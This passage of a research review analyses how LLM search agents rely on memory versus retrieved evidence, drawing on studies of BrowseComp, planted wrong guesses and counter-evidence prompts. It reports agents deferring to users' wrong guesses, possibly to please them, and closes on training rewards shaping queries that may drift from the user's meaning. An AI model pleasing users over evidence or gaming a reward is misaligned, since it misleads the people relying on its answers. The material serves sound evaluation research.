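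Smaller models seem to answer far fewer questions from memory. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of running search agents on a random sample of 300 BrowseComp questions. Without tools, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 2.7% correctly and Tongyi Deep Research, the Alibaba agent from the medical study, answered 2.3%. Memory alone can therefore explain very little of either model's BrowseComp score.

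Closed-book accuracy also measures only what a model can guess when asked. A model that could have named Idaho from memory might still have found it through the clues. The team had to interfere with the search to learn what agents do when they have a search tool.

### Searching with the supporting pages removed

For the second diagnostic, the team removed the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left the irrelevant ones and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual but could not find support for the right answer. The figures below again count a question as answered if any of four tries was right.

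| Model | No search tool | Search with supporting pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. The team concludes that agents use search to confirm their own hypotheses and that this process fails when they find no confirmation.

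The result counts against the version of that claim in which agents hold on to their guesses whatever they find. Such agents would have kept their correct guesses and scored close to the closed-book level, but the average score fell by about three-quarters. These agents must have been giving up correct guesses, or never forming them once they had started to search. The fall fits better with a more cautious and fairly sound research habit, in which an agent guesses, looks for support and drops the guess if it finds none.

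When searching, an agent could report that it had found nothing, though the judge model would mark that response wrong because it contained no exact answer. The default search instructions were to cross-check sources, note uncertainty, avoid unsupported speculation and answer once the agent had enough information. The software forced a final answer, based on the information gathered so far, only when an agent exceeded 250 steps or its text limit. The closed-book instructions, by contrast, were to commit to a best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain.

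So the two conditions differ both in whether the model can search and in how hard they push it to guess. The team doesn't report how often agents declined to answer, so abstention might explain a small part of the fall or most of it. The team thinks a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when search fails to support it. Doing so maximises the score on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, but a user might well prefer to hear that the evidence was missing.

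Misleading pages could also have contributed. With the supporting documents gone, the most relevant-looking pages left were the hard negatives, which the team suggests led agents away from correct answers. If so, those agents trusted retrieved text too readily rather than ignoring it in favor of their own guesses.

Clutter in the model's context is a third possible explanation. Yen and colleagues found that search can push a model below its closed-book score even when nobody has removed anything. On DeepSearchQA, another test of long searches, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9.3 without tools but only 4.7 with a simple search loop that pasted the full content of ten pages into its context after every query. It scored 34.3 when it received short snippets, chose which pages to open and periodically summarised its progress. On BrowseComp, the simple loop often overflowed the model's context, and the software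 then fell back to an answer without tools. In those cases the agent answered from memory because of how the software worked, regardless of its own search habits.

A better experiment would give every condition the same instructions about guessing and count the refusals. It would also compare useless search results with an empty results page, to separate the effect of misleading text from that of finding no support.

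### Agents that miss the key page rarely get the answer

Liu and colleagues left the documents in place and recorded which agents found them. They ran six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same search engine and software. For each question, they used human labels for "gold" documents, whose content is enough to derive the answer, and for a wider set of relevant evidence. The average question has 2.9 gold documents and 6.1 evidence documents.

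On 366 of the questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they retrieved one and 2.2% of the time when they didn't. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap, because the comparison is between agents on the same questions.

The 2.2% seems to conflict with closed-book scores of 20% or more, and a difference in models doesn't explain the gap, because GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro appear in both studies, with closed-book scores between 22.5% and 25.5%. The 2.2% is consistent with the second diagnostic in *LiveBrowseComp*, where agents deprived of supporting pages averaged 6.2% over four tries, which could be as little as 1.6% per try. In both studies, agents with a search tool seldom gave a right answer without finding the page that supports it.

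The two results can both hold because a correct guess helps an agent find the page. Suppose an agent suspects Idaho from the start and searches for the height of the Idaho capitol. The search engine returns a gold document, the agent answers correctly, and the attempt falls in the 73.8% group. Questions the agent could have answered from memory therefore tend to be ones for which it retrieved the evidence. The other group is mostly questions on which the agent had no guess or a wrong one, so its accuracy there would be low even if most of its correct answers in the first group came from memory.

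Liu and colleagues treat the 2.2% as a limit on how often agents succeed purely from memory, and they say it can't separate skill at writing queries from prior knowledge that informs them. The result makes it unlikely that these agents often answer without evidence, but it doesn't show whether they found that evidence by following clues or by checking a guess.

The study also found that incorrect attempts were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that most failures come from hasty confirmation, because an agent that accepted the first apparent support for a wrong guess would stop early. In five of the six agents, more than half of the errors came from attempts that never retrieved a gold document, and in most of those attempts the agent hadn't reached any relevant document. Liu and colleagues describe the extra searching as reasonable persistence by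 an agent that still lacks an answer. In some of the long failures, the agent may have kept looking for support for a wrong guess, as with the Himalayan monal, while in others it may have searched from the clues without finding the answer.

They recommend breaking Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's attachment to its initial hypotheses because that agent had the largest share of failures that never reached relevant material. That is reasonable to try, but the measure shows only that the agent's queries missed the relevant material, not that it was attached to its initial hypotheses.

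Their evidence on rewording is similarly mixed. They classify a query as a repeat if it shares nearly all its words with the previous one and as a pivot if it shares less than a quarter. Near-identical repeats made up 5.0% of moves for the weakest agent, GPT-OSS-120B, and at most 1.5% for the others, while pivots made up between 44% and 70%. These figures are consistent with healthy exploration, but word overlap can't detect a paraphrase, so an agent that kept asking about the same wrong candidate in different words would also appear to pivot constantly.

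### Where the content of a query comes from

The third diagnostic in *LiveBrowseComp* traces where the key information in each query first appeared. A query is model-originated if that information appeared first in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it came from the search results. For every model tested, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in the later stages of an attempt.

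The team interprets this as searching led by the model's own hypotheses. But a model can search for its own ideas without trying to confirm them. When Kimi K2.6 worked through state capitals, the names probably came from its memory, since they are common knowledge, but it used them to rule states out. Similarly, a doctor might recall the plausible diseases and order a test for each, and the tests are useful because they can show that a guess is wrong.

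Queries built from the question's own clues also don't clearly fit either category, because their key information comes from neither the model nor a search result. If the team counted reworded clues as the model's reasoning, some of the queries it classed as model-originated were built from those clues.

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer classification. It turns each attempt into a graph whose nodes are the original question, the queries, the final answer and the model's prior knowledge. An arrow into a query shows that part of its content came from a requirement in the question, a fact retrieved by an earlier query, an earlier search that visibly failed, or prior knowledge. A language model draws the arrows between queries, one query at a time, and must cite evidence in the log for each arrow. Content is attributed to prior knowledge only if neither the question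 nor any earlier result can explain it.

To check the method, people drew the graphs by hand for 100 attempts by five agents. Of 7,432 arrows, 71.4% carried retrieved evidence, 11.1% carried a requirement from the question, 8.8% carried prior knowledge and 8.7% marked a response to a failed search. Those attempts contained 4,109 queries. Each query can have at most one prior-knowledge arrow, and some of the 656 such arrows may lead to final answers instead, so between 14% and 16% of the queries contained something the agent had introduced without support.

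That is far below the "more than half" in *LiveBrowseComp*. The agents differ, and one of them, MiroThinker, issued about 60% of the queries in the hand-drawn graphs, but the counting rules probably matter more. Suppose an agent thinks of Idaho at its second step and finds a page about Idaho at its third. Under the *LiveBrowseComp* rule, a query about Idaho at step twenty is still model-originated, because the name first appeared in the model's reasoning. Sang and colleagues would trace the same query to the page found at step three, if that page supplied something the query used. The *LiveBrowseComp* rule therefore still counts an idea as the model's after the agent has found support for it, while theirs does not. It would also make the model-originated share rise over an attempt, as the team found, because each early guess carries over into later queries.

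The second rule seems more useful for judging whether agents confirm their guesses, but neither rule is sufficient. An agent can find accurate information about a wrong candidate answer and base its later queries on it, and those queries would all appear well supported.

The team also found in the logs that agents often ignore evidence they have retrieved. They counted a supporting document as used if its content appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The share of supporting documents used was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1.

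These rates probably exaggerate the neglect. Liu and colleagues found that, depending on the agent, 6% to 23% of searches brought in new evidence and 20% to 29% returned only evidence the agent had already seen. An agent has little reason to discuss a page again, so many of the unused retrievals may have been repeats. Agents also usually answered the disputed questions correctly when they retrieved a gold document, which would be unlikely if they ignored most of what they found. Still, they do neglect some evidence. Even in the agents most limited by finding evidence, more than a third of the errors occurred after the agent had retrieved a gold document.

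### What SearchAtlas shows about five agents

Sang and colleagues applied their automated method to 1,350 attempts at 270 questions. Three of the five agents were trained for search: WebSailor, MiroThinker and Tongyi Deep Research. The other two were GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B running in Tongyi's software. The researchers say the Qwen3-32B agent had the least search training. The table covers only the 150 BrowseComp questions.

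| Agent | Median graph size (nodes) | Queries combining several earlier results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker | 103 | 29% | 39.3% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 67 | 39% | 49.3% |
| WebSailor | 27 | 39% | 14.0% |
| Tongyi software with GPT-5 | 21 | 32% | 45.3% |
| Tongyi software with Qwen3-32B | 6 | 8% | 4.0% |

The graph size includes a few nodes for the question, the answer and prior knowledge, so the Qwen3-32B variant typically made only a handful of searches. It seldom combined earlier results and almost never succeeded. Tongyi Deep Research, the trained agent in the same software, searched about ten times as much and built many more of its queries on what it had already found. That goes against the simple view that training for search just teaches agents to guess and check. But Tongyi Deep Research was built on a different base model and went through several kinds of training,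 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a reward.

The graphs also show which of the question's clues an agent dropped before reaching its answer. One measure counts a clue as used if it appeared in any query. A second counts it only if it appeared on the chain of queries that led to the answer, which excludes side branches the agent abandoned. Sang and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked an agent's correct attempts above its incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On BrowseComp, the first measure scored 0.459, no better than chance, and the second scored 0.764. Correct answers therefore tended to come from attempts in which the clues shaped the path to the answer, while searching for a clue at some point did little to predict success.

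Unsupported prior knowledge was a weaker and less consistent warning sign. The researchers combined measures of the shape of the evidence, the use of clues, and reliance on prior knowledge in reaching the answer into one score. Adding the prior-knowledge measure to the other two raised the ranking score from 0.816 to 0.855 on BrowseComp and from 0.779 to 0.840 on WebWalker-Hard, a set of 70 questions whose clues an agent can check independently. On 25 questions of the same type from DeepSearchQA, however, the prior-knowledge measure alone scored 0.305, meaning that correct attempts tended to rely on memory more than incorrect ones. The set is small, but a remembered fact is often true, and an agent that uses one isn't necessarily searching badly. The automated method is also less reliable at labelling prior knowledge than at building the graph as a whole.

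In one printed case of confirmatory search going wrong, the Qwen3-32B variant linked a question's clues to Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic without any supporting evidence. It then kept gathering material about them, even though it had retrieved facts that contradicted the question. The attempt received a high combined score because the agent had applied the question's clues in an orderly sequence to the wrong candidate.

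The researchers found 68 wrong attempts with high scores, as well as correct attempts with low scores. The Qwen3-32B variant produced 32 of the 68, compared with 3 from MiroThinker and 4 from Tongyi Deep Research, but it was also wrong far more often and so had more chances to appear in that group. The next section covers experiments that deliberately plant a wrong guess, which can show more directly how readily an agent abandons it.

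### Questions about the last ninety days

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces a benchmark on which the models' memories should be almost useless. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, covering world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The benchmark excludes well-known events, which a model might have learned about through late updates to its training.

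One example in the team's documentation starts from an eight-minute film released in March 2026. The question describes a film made by two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method from the 1970s, with a single person as director and lead actor. The answer is the film's title, *Where do I go from Here?*

People wrote the questions, and separate reviewers traced the evidence for each, looked for alternative answers and tried to find older sources that would make the recent ones unnecessary. The team discarded a question if any of three annotators could solve it within 30 minutes. Other people then attempted questions from both BrowseComp and the new benchmark, spending at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which suggests the two tests are about equally hard for humans.

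Without search tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table gives their accuracy with search, averaged over four tries.

| Model | BrowseComp | New benchmark | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
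| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The team describes the fall as roughly 25 to 40 points. That range covers nine of the eleven models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro fell by 23.1 points and DeepSeek v3.2 by 13.8.

The team also concludes that a model's rank on BrowseComp no longer reliably predicts its rank on the new test. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on the new test. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation is about 0.77 for all eleven models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. The same three models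 lead both tests, so BrowseComp was still a good guide to relative search ability for most of this group.

The human results make it unlikely that the new questions are simply harder, so the most natural explanation for the fall in scores is that the models' memory no longer helped them. It is less clear how memory had helped them before. If the team is right that the models were confirming remembered answers, those that knew the most beforehand should have fallen the furthest. MiniMax M2.5 had about twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.0 but fell only slightly further, by 32.4 points compared with 30.5. With so few models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that confirming remembered answers isn't the whole explanation.

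Memory also helps an agent discover answers, because background knowledge of a field lets it choose better search terms, recognise promising pages and reject implausible candidates. Questions about obscure new events remove some of that help as well as the chance to guess the answer. Human searchers may have depended less on such knowledge. Differences in web access could also matter, because the agents read pages as extracted text through one search service.

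Search length fits the team's account somewhat better. On BrowseComp, agents finished a noticeable cluster of questions in very few turns, and that cluster largely disappeared on the new benchmark. The team interprets the short searches as quick checks of remembered answers. Some may instead have been short because the question was easy or the first query was well chosen, since Liu and colleagues also found that successful agents tend to reach the evidence early.

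The scores on the new benchmark are the best evidence in any of these studies that agents can discover answers. The models answered less than 2% of the questions correctly without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it, about as many as the human searchers or somewhat more. They must have found nearly all of those answers during the search. Some of the clues still require memory. One question refers to an agency whose acronym is also an English interrogative pronoun, and an agent has to know of the World Health Organization to understand it. The rest of that question leads to a recently disclosed vulnerability in the program WorkTime, which the agent has to look up.

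## What happens when the guess in the query is wrong?

Guessing an answer and then testing it is a sound method when answers are hard to find but easy to check. One BrowseComp question asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about the rest of its series, including that the fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the series from scratch could take a very long search, but an agent that has one in mind can check each clue with a query or two. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted the tool calls that agents made on BrowseComp. GLM-4.5 made about 75 calls to reach an answer and 18 to check one. But on the easier benchmark GAIA, another model, K2, made 6.2 calls to answer a question and 5.8 to check the answer.

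A check that takes few tool calls is useful only if it rejects wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 attempt each question eight times, then used the same model to search for evidence on each proposed answer and give it a confidence score. Votes weighted by those scores were right 45% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a simple majority vote, and took about 100 extra tool calls. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 extra calls and reached only 40.8%. The checks thus separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But they were separate runs, and an agent that checks its own guess midway through a search may already have gathered evidence that favors that guess.

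### When a check can prove the guess wrong

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) works out when it makes sense to test a guess on cases that fit it. It starts from a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find it. Many people guessed "increasing by 2" and proposed triples such as 6-8-10. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so every such triple got a yes. Only a triple they expected to fail, such as 2-4-7, could show them their guess was too narrow.

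Wason concluded that people seek confirmation. Klayman and Ha argue that this habit misled them only because of how their guess happened to relate to the rule. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the triple 1-3-5 would have fitted the guess and received the answer "no". Looking for disconfirmation can mean testing cases where the guess predicts a "no", or running whichever test is most likely to prove the guess wrong. The two are the same in Wason's task but often differ elsewhere.

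Suppose that a share p of all cases has the property of interest and that the guess, though wrong, covers about the same share. Then:

chance that a case inside the guess exposes the error = chance that a case outside it does × (1 − p) ÷ p

If one case in ten has the property, and the guess wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, then testing a case inside the guess is nine times as likely to expose an error as testing one outside it. This is because there are nine times as many cases outside the guess as inside it.

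The analogy with search is loose, because a search question usually asks for one thing and not a rule, but it suggests that naming a candidate in a query is often the quickest way to refute it. In the previous section's question about the state bird, a query about Idaho's population growth could return a figure other than 2.1%, which would count against Idaho. Uttarakhand has a state bird whether or not the state fits the other clues, so a query that finds the bird is no evidence for or against Uttarakhand.

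### How much should supporting evidence count?

Most checks fall between these extremes, and Bayes' rule shows how much difference the query makes. In an invented example, an agent gives its guess a 0.30 chance of being right and looks for a page that seems to support it. A query that names the guess finds such a page with probability 0.9 if the guess is true and 0.7 if it is false. A neutral query, built only from the question's clues, finds one with probability 0.6 if the guess is true and 0.1 if it is false. After finding support, the agent should believe its guess with these probabilities:

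query naming the guess: (0.30 × 0.9) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.36

neutral query: (0.30 × 0.6) ÷ (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72

The agent can reasonably run the query that names the guess, but it would be twice as confident as it should be if it treated the result as if it had come from the neutral query. Running more queries of the same kind helps only slowly. The agent would need seven independent successes to raise its belief to about 0.71, and queries that share a name tend to return overlapping pages, so their results aren't independent.

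The neutral query has a drawback too, since it finds no support 40% of the time even when the guess is right. When a search finds no support, the query that named the guess is slightly more informative, lowering the agent's belief in the guess to about 0.13, compared with 0.16 for the neutral query. An agent can therefore learn from naming its guess if it counts a lack of support as evidence against the guess.

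Searches can often turn up support for a false guess, partly because of how the search engine ranks documents. A lexical retriever ranks them by the words they share with the query, so if the query contains a wrong name, documents that repeat the name rank higher and documents that mention only the right answer rank lower. The agent then sees a page of results about its own guess and might take this as a sign that the guess is relevant.

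### A wrong answer planted by the user

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a wrong guess affects an agent's search. They wrote a program that generates small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. In the 200 worlds for this experiment, the agent had to say who wrote an invented work. Three documents, written as first-hand records from the time, supported the right author, and three later records credited someone else. The agent could make up to eight tool calls to search by keyword or open documents. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user added that they thought the wrongly credited person was the author but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

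The invented names keep the agents from answering from memory. The design also ensures that the collection contains support for the wrong guess, which is harsher than the Bayesian example. On the real web, a search for a wrong guess may return nothing.

Xiao and Yu tested ten models but excluded Claude Fable 5 from this experiment because it often returned empty responses, more often in one condition than in the other. The table gives the change in percentage points for the other nine. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the right author.

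| Model | Accuracy lost | Fall in retrieving counter-evidence | Fall in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
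| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The last three models scored slightly higher with the wrong guess, but the differences could be due to chance. Based on the confidence intervals, the wrong guess is unlikely to lower their scores by more than about 2 points. A wrong guess from the user therefore doesn't necessarily mislead a search agent, even when half of the relevant documents support the guess.

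The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. Luna retrieved some in 76% of trials without the planted guess but in only 20.5% with it. The planted name appeared in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and the share of its results pages that leaned towards the wrong author rose from 40% to 84%. Sol changed in much the same way. Sol never gave the planted answer in the 66 trials where it opened counter-evidence, so its errors seem to have come almost entirely from not encountering such evidence.

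This pattern could arise because the retriever favors documents that match the wording of the query, or because the agent prefers supportive evidence. Xiao and Yu say they can't separate these explanations, because their search tool matches the same words that the agent repeats. One way to test them would be to rerun the agents' queries without the planted name and check whether the search returns the counter-evidence.

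Qwen3-Next mostly failed to open the counter-evidence. With the planted guess, it still retrieved some in 66% of trials, but it opened a document in only 39% of those, compared with 77% without the guess. It may have had a rough indication of what it was skipping, since each search result included a nine-word preview that often revealed the author's name.

Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence about as often as before, but often ignored it. In trials where it opened counter-evidence, MiniMax M2.5 still ended with the planted answer 45% of the time, compared with 23% when the user hadn't suggested anything. The figures were 25% and 1% for GLM-5, and 18% and 5% for Haiku 4.5. They may be a little high, because the measure counts any incorrect response that contains the wrong author's full name.

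### The order of results and the pull of a dead end

A wrong guess in the query could do further harm by changing which document the retriever ranks first. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one unrelated document, and changed only their order. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models with reliable data. When they gave the agents the full text of all the evidence at once, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next.

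The agents had three tool calls in this experiment, so many may have opened the first document and had few calls left to look further. Opus 5, which the planted guess hadn't harmed, had a wrong-answer rate 26 points higher when the wrong document came first. But in the 58 of those trials where it opened the right document, it never chose the wrong answer. If naming a wrong guess in the query pushes a page that supports it to the top, the ranking might mislead even a model that isn't swayed by the user's opinion. Xiao and Yu didn't test the two effects together.

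Another experiment tested what happens after an agent has followed a wrong lead for a while. The agent started with either a history of ten searches that led to a dead end or an equally long history of irrelevant searches. Without any history, every model found the productive line of search. Qwen3-Next found it in 87% of trials after the irrelevant searches but in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models' success rates were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points lower after the dead end, and MiniMax M2.5's didn't change.

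It made no detectable difference whether the agent was told that the earlier work was its own or someone else's. That counts against the idea that agents persist because they are attached to their own work. A simpler explanation is that the names and topics in the history lead the agent to write more queries of the same kind.

### Do instructions to look for counter-evidence help?

Xiao and Yu tried two remedies on six models. Each remedy was a sentence added to the agent's instructions. The first told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, and the second told it to read at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured with the wrong guess still in the query.

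| Model | Search against: opened | Search against: accuracy | Read both: opened | Read both: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

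Telling Sol to search against its hypothesis undid almost all of the harm. Telling it to read both sides helped only half as much, probably because that instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen, and Sol often hadn't seen the right author.

With the instruction, GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points, more than it had lost from the wrong guess, though it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. Even without a planted guess, it had not chosen an author in about a fifth of trials, so the instruction may have helped it weigh conflicting documents and choose a side.

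MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't establish why, but the instruction can mislead an agent that already favors the right author, since evidence against that author supports a wrong one. MiniMax M2.5 was also the model most affected by the order of results, so it may be poor at judging which of two conflicting documents to believe. If so, reading more widely would expose it to more documents that could mislead it.

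In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction more cleanly, using a version of Wason's number game. Language models had to find hidden rules by proposing triples, with up to 45 tests per game and no search tool. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Two techniques developed for people raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average. One was to tell the model to construct a triple opposite to its last one in some respect. The other was to ask it to find two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't.

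Those averages match the results for the six models that reason at length before replying, but the benefit depends on the model, even in this simple game. For the five models tested without such reasoning, the published scores average 19% with the ordinary instructions, 25% with the opposites technique and 13% with the two-rule technique.

The game also gives a truthful yes or no to every test, so a model that tries to refute its guess gets reliable information. A search agent gets whatever the retriever ranks highest, some of which may be false. That could explain why the same advice backfired for MiniMax M2.5.

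### Whose guess is it?

A user's wrong guess may mislead an agent for reasons unrelated to how it searches. The agent may trust the user or try to please them, and Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their results fit these explanations as well as confirmation bias. Right guesses from the user generally raised accuracy, by as much as 30.5 points for Luna. A wrong guess lowered Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, so sharing a guess with Luna would help only if the guess were right more than about 59% of the time.

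The effects were weaker when the agent supplied the guess. Xiao and Yu asked agents to state a hypothesis before searching, and accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points. Only the 9.5-point gain, by GLM-5, was detectable. This is a weak test of whether agents confirm their own guesses, because the worlds are fictional. The agent has no knowledge from which to form a guess and little reason to believe one. In ordinary use, an agent's guess comes from memory, and the agent may be much more confident in it.

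The rest of the setting is also artificial. The documents have a median length of about 17 words, so an agent can't overlook the key sentence on a long page. A keyword ranker may exaggerate the echo compared with a search engine that ranks by meaning. The nine models differ in many ways besides how their developers rewarded them, so comparing them can't show the effect of any training method.

### Replaying a model's own mistake

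In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked each model BrowseComp-Plus questions with no tools, recorded a wrong answer, and put it into a new conversation as an earlier guess. When a model had given no usable wrong answer, they used one from a similar question in the search runs. The search engine in these runs compares meanings instead of matching words.

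Two agents first searched freely on 100 questions. When the conversation included a wrong guess, the share of final answers that matched it rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron-3-Nano. Accuracy changed much less, from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. Repeating one of the Qwen3.5 runs unchanged shifted its accuracy by 4 points, so differences of this size may be noise. The wrong guesses seem to have mostly replaced other failures rather than correct answers.

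There was little sign of the echo. Qwen3.5 mentioned the wrong answer in 9 percentage points more of its queries, but it found the page containing the right answer about as often as before. The search engine may be one reason. Another may be that BrowseComp questions contain many clues, so a query with a wrong name can still lead to the right pages.

Pagadala and colleagues then selected 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron and tested four conditions, each with and without the wrong guess:

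- The agent searched unaided.
- The page with the answer came first in the agent's initial results, but the agent had to choose to open it.
- The agent received a neutral passage at the start, which didn't contain the answer.
- The agent received a decisive passage at the start, taken from the pages that settle the question.

Placing the page first made it visible every time, but the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the episodes. Accuracy rose over unaided search by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 points for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance. Giving the agents the decisive passage raised accuracy over unaided search by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 points for Nemotron. Most of that gain came from the passage's content, since accuracy was 51.0 and 22.4 points higher than with the neutral passage. These averages combine episodes with and without the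 wrong guess.

When given the decisive passage, Qwen3.5 answered 21 of 25 questions correctly with its earlier error in the conversation and 23 without it. Nemotron answered 9 of 26 correctly with its error there and 12 without it. Nemotron's larger problem was failing to stop searching. In 19 of 51 episodes, it used all 20 rounds despite having the answer from the start, then returned nothing when the software prompted it for a final answer.

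The study mainly reports accuracy for these conditions, and gives the number of answers that repeated the error only for unaided search. In that condition, Qwen3.5 repeated the error in 2 of 25 episodes and Nemotron in none of 25. Nemotron's zero isn't reassuring, because 68% of its episodes ended without an answer the scoring program could read.

Pagadala and colleagues ran a larger experiment, without search tools, that shows more clearly when models repeat their errors. They gave four models different amounts of evidence on 709 questions, after an earlier turn in which the model had confidently stated its wrong answer. The table gives the share of responses that repeated the error.

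| Model | No evidence | On-topic text only | Relevant pages without the answer | Pages including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 95.4% | 37.9% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 94.8% | 50.0% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6% | 63.0% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Nemotron | 96.6% | 88.9% | 75.3% | 27.5% |

The first column isn't surprising, since each model had already given that answer on its own. In the last column, three of the four models nearly always dropped a wrong guess when the evidence contained the answer. Nemotron often kept the wrong guess, and its accuracy was 16.1 points lower than when it had the same evidence but no earlier answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron repeated it 49.1% of the time.

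This looks more hopeful than the results from the fictional worlds, where models failed to heed counter-evidence. The difference may be that few of these passages mentioned the wrong answer, whereas the fictional worlds always contained documents supporting it. A model may easily give up a guess when all the evidence points elsewhere but still struggle when its sources disagree.

The two middle columns are closer to a typical failed search, in which the agent has read plenty of related text but hasn't found the answer. A stated guess is most harmful in this case, because the agent can repeat it instead of admitting that it doesn't know. With on-topic text and no earlier guess, Gemma 4 declined to answer 383 questions. After it had confidently stated a wrong answer, it still declined to answer 190 of them but repeated the error on 160.

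Pagadala and colleagues also told models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis, compare it with the evidence and abstain if the evidence was insufficient. In a small test on nine questions, Nemotron's correct responses went from 31 to 29 out of 72, so the instruction did not improve accuracy. But its wrong answers fell from 39 to 25, mainly because it abstained more often. That would be an improvement for most users, although it would not increase an answer-correctness reward.

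## Why do trained queries turn into keyword strings, and is that gaming?

The wrong guesses in the previous section changed what a query was about. Training can also change a query's wording, sometimes until it no longer resembles anything a person would write. Usually only a retriever processes the query, and a reward that depends on the retrieved results gives the model no reason to make the query readable to people. Odd wording is harmless if the query keeps the user's meaning, but the reward often doesn't reflect whether it does.

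### How repeating a word changes the ranking

A lexical retriever scores a document by adding up weights for the words it shares with the query. In BM25, the most widely used formula of this kind, a word has more weight if the document uses it often for its length and if few other documents contain it. Repeating a word in the query typically adds its weight again:

document's score = sum, over the different words in the query, of (number of times the word appears in the query × its weight in the document)

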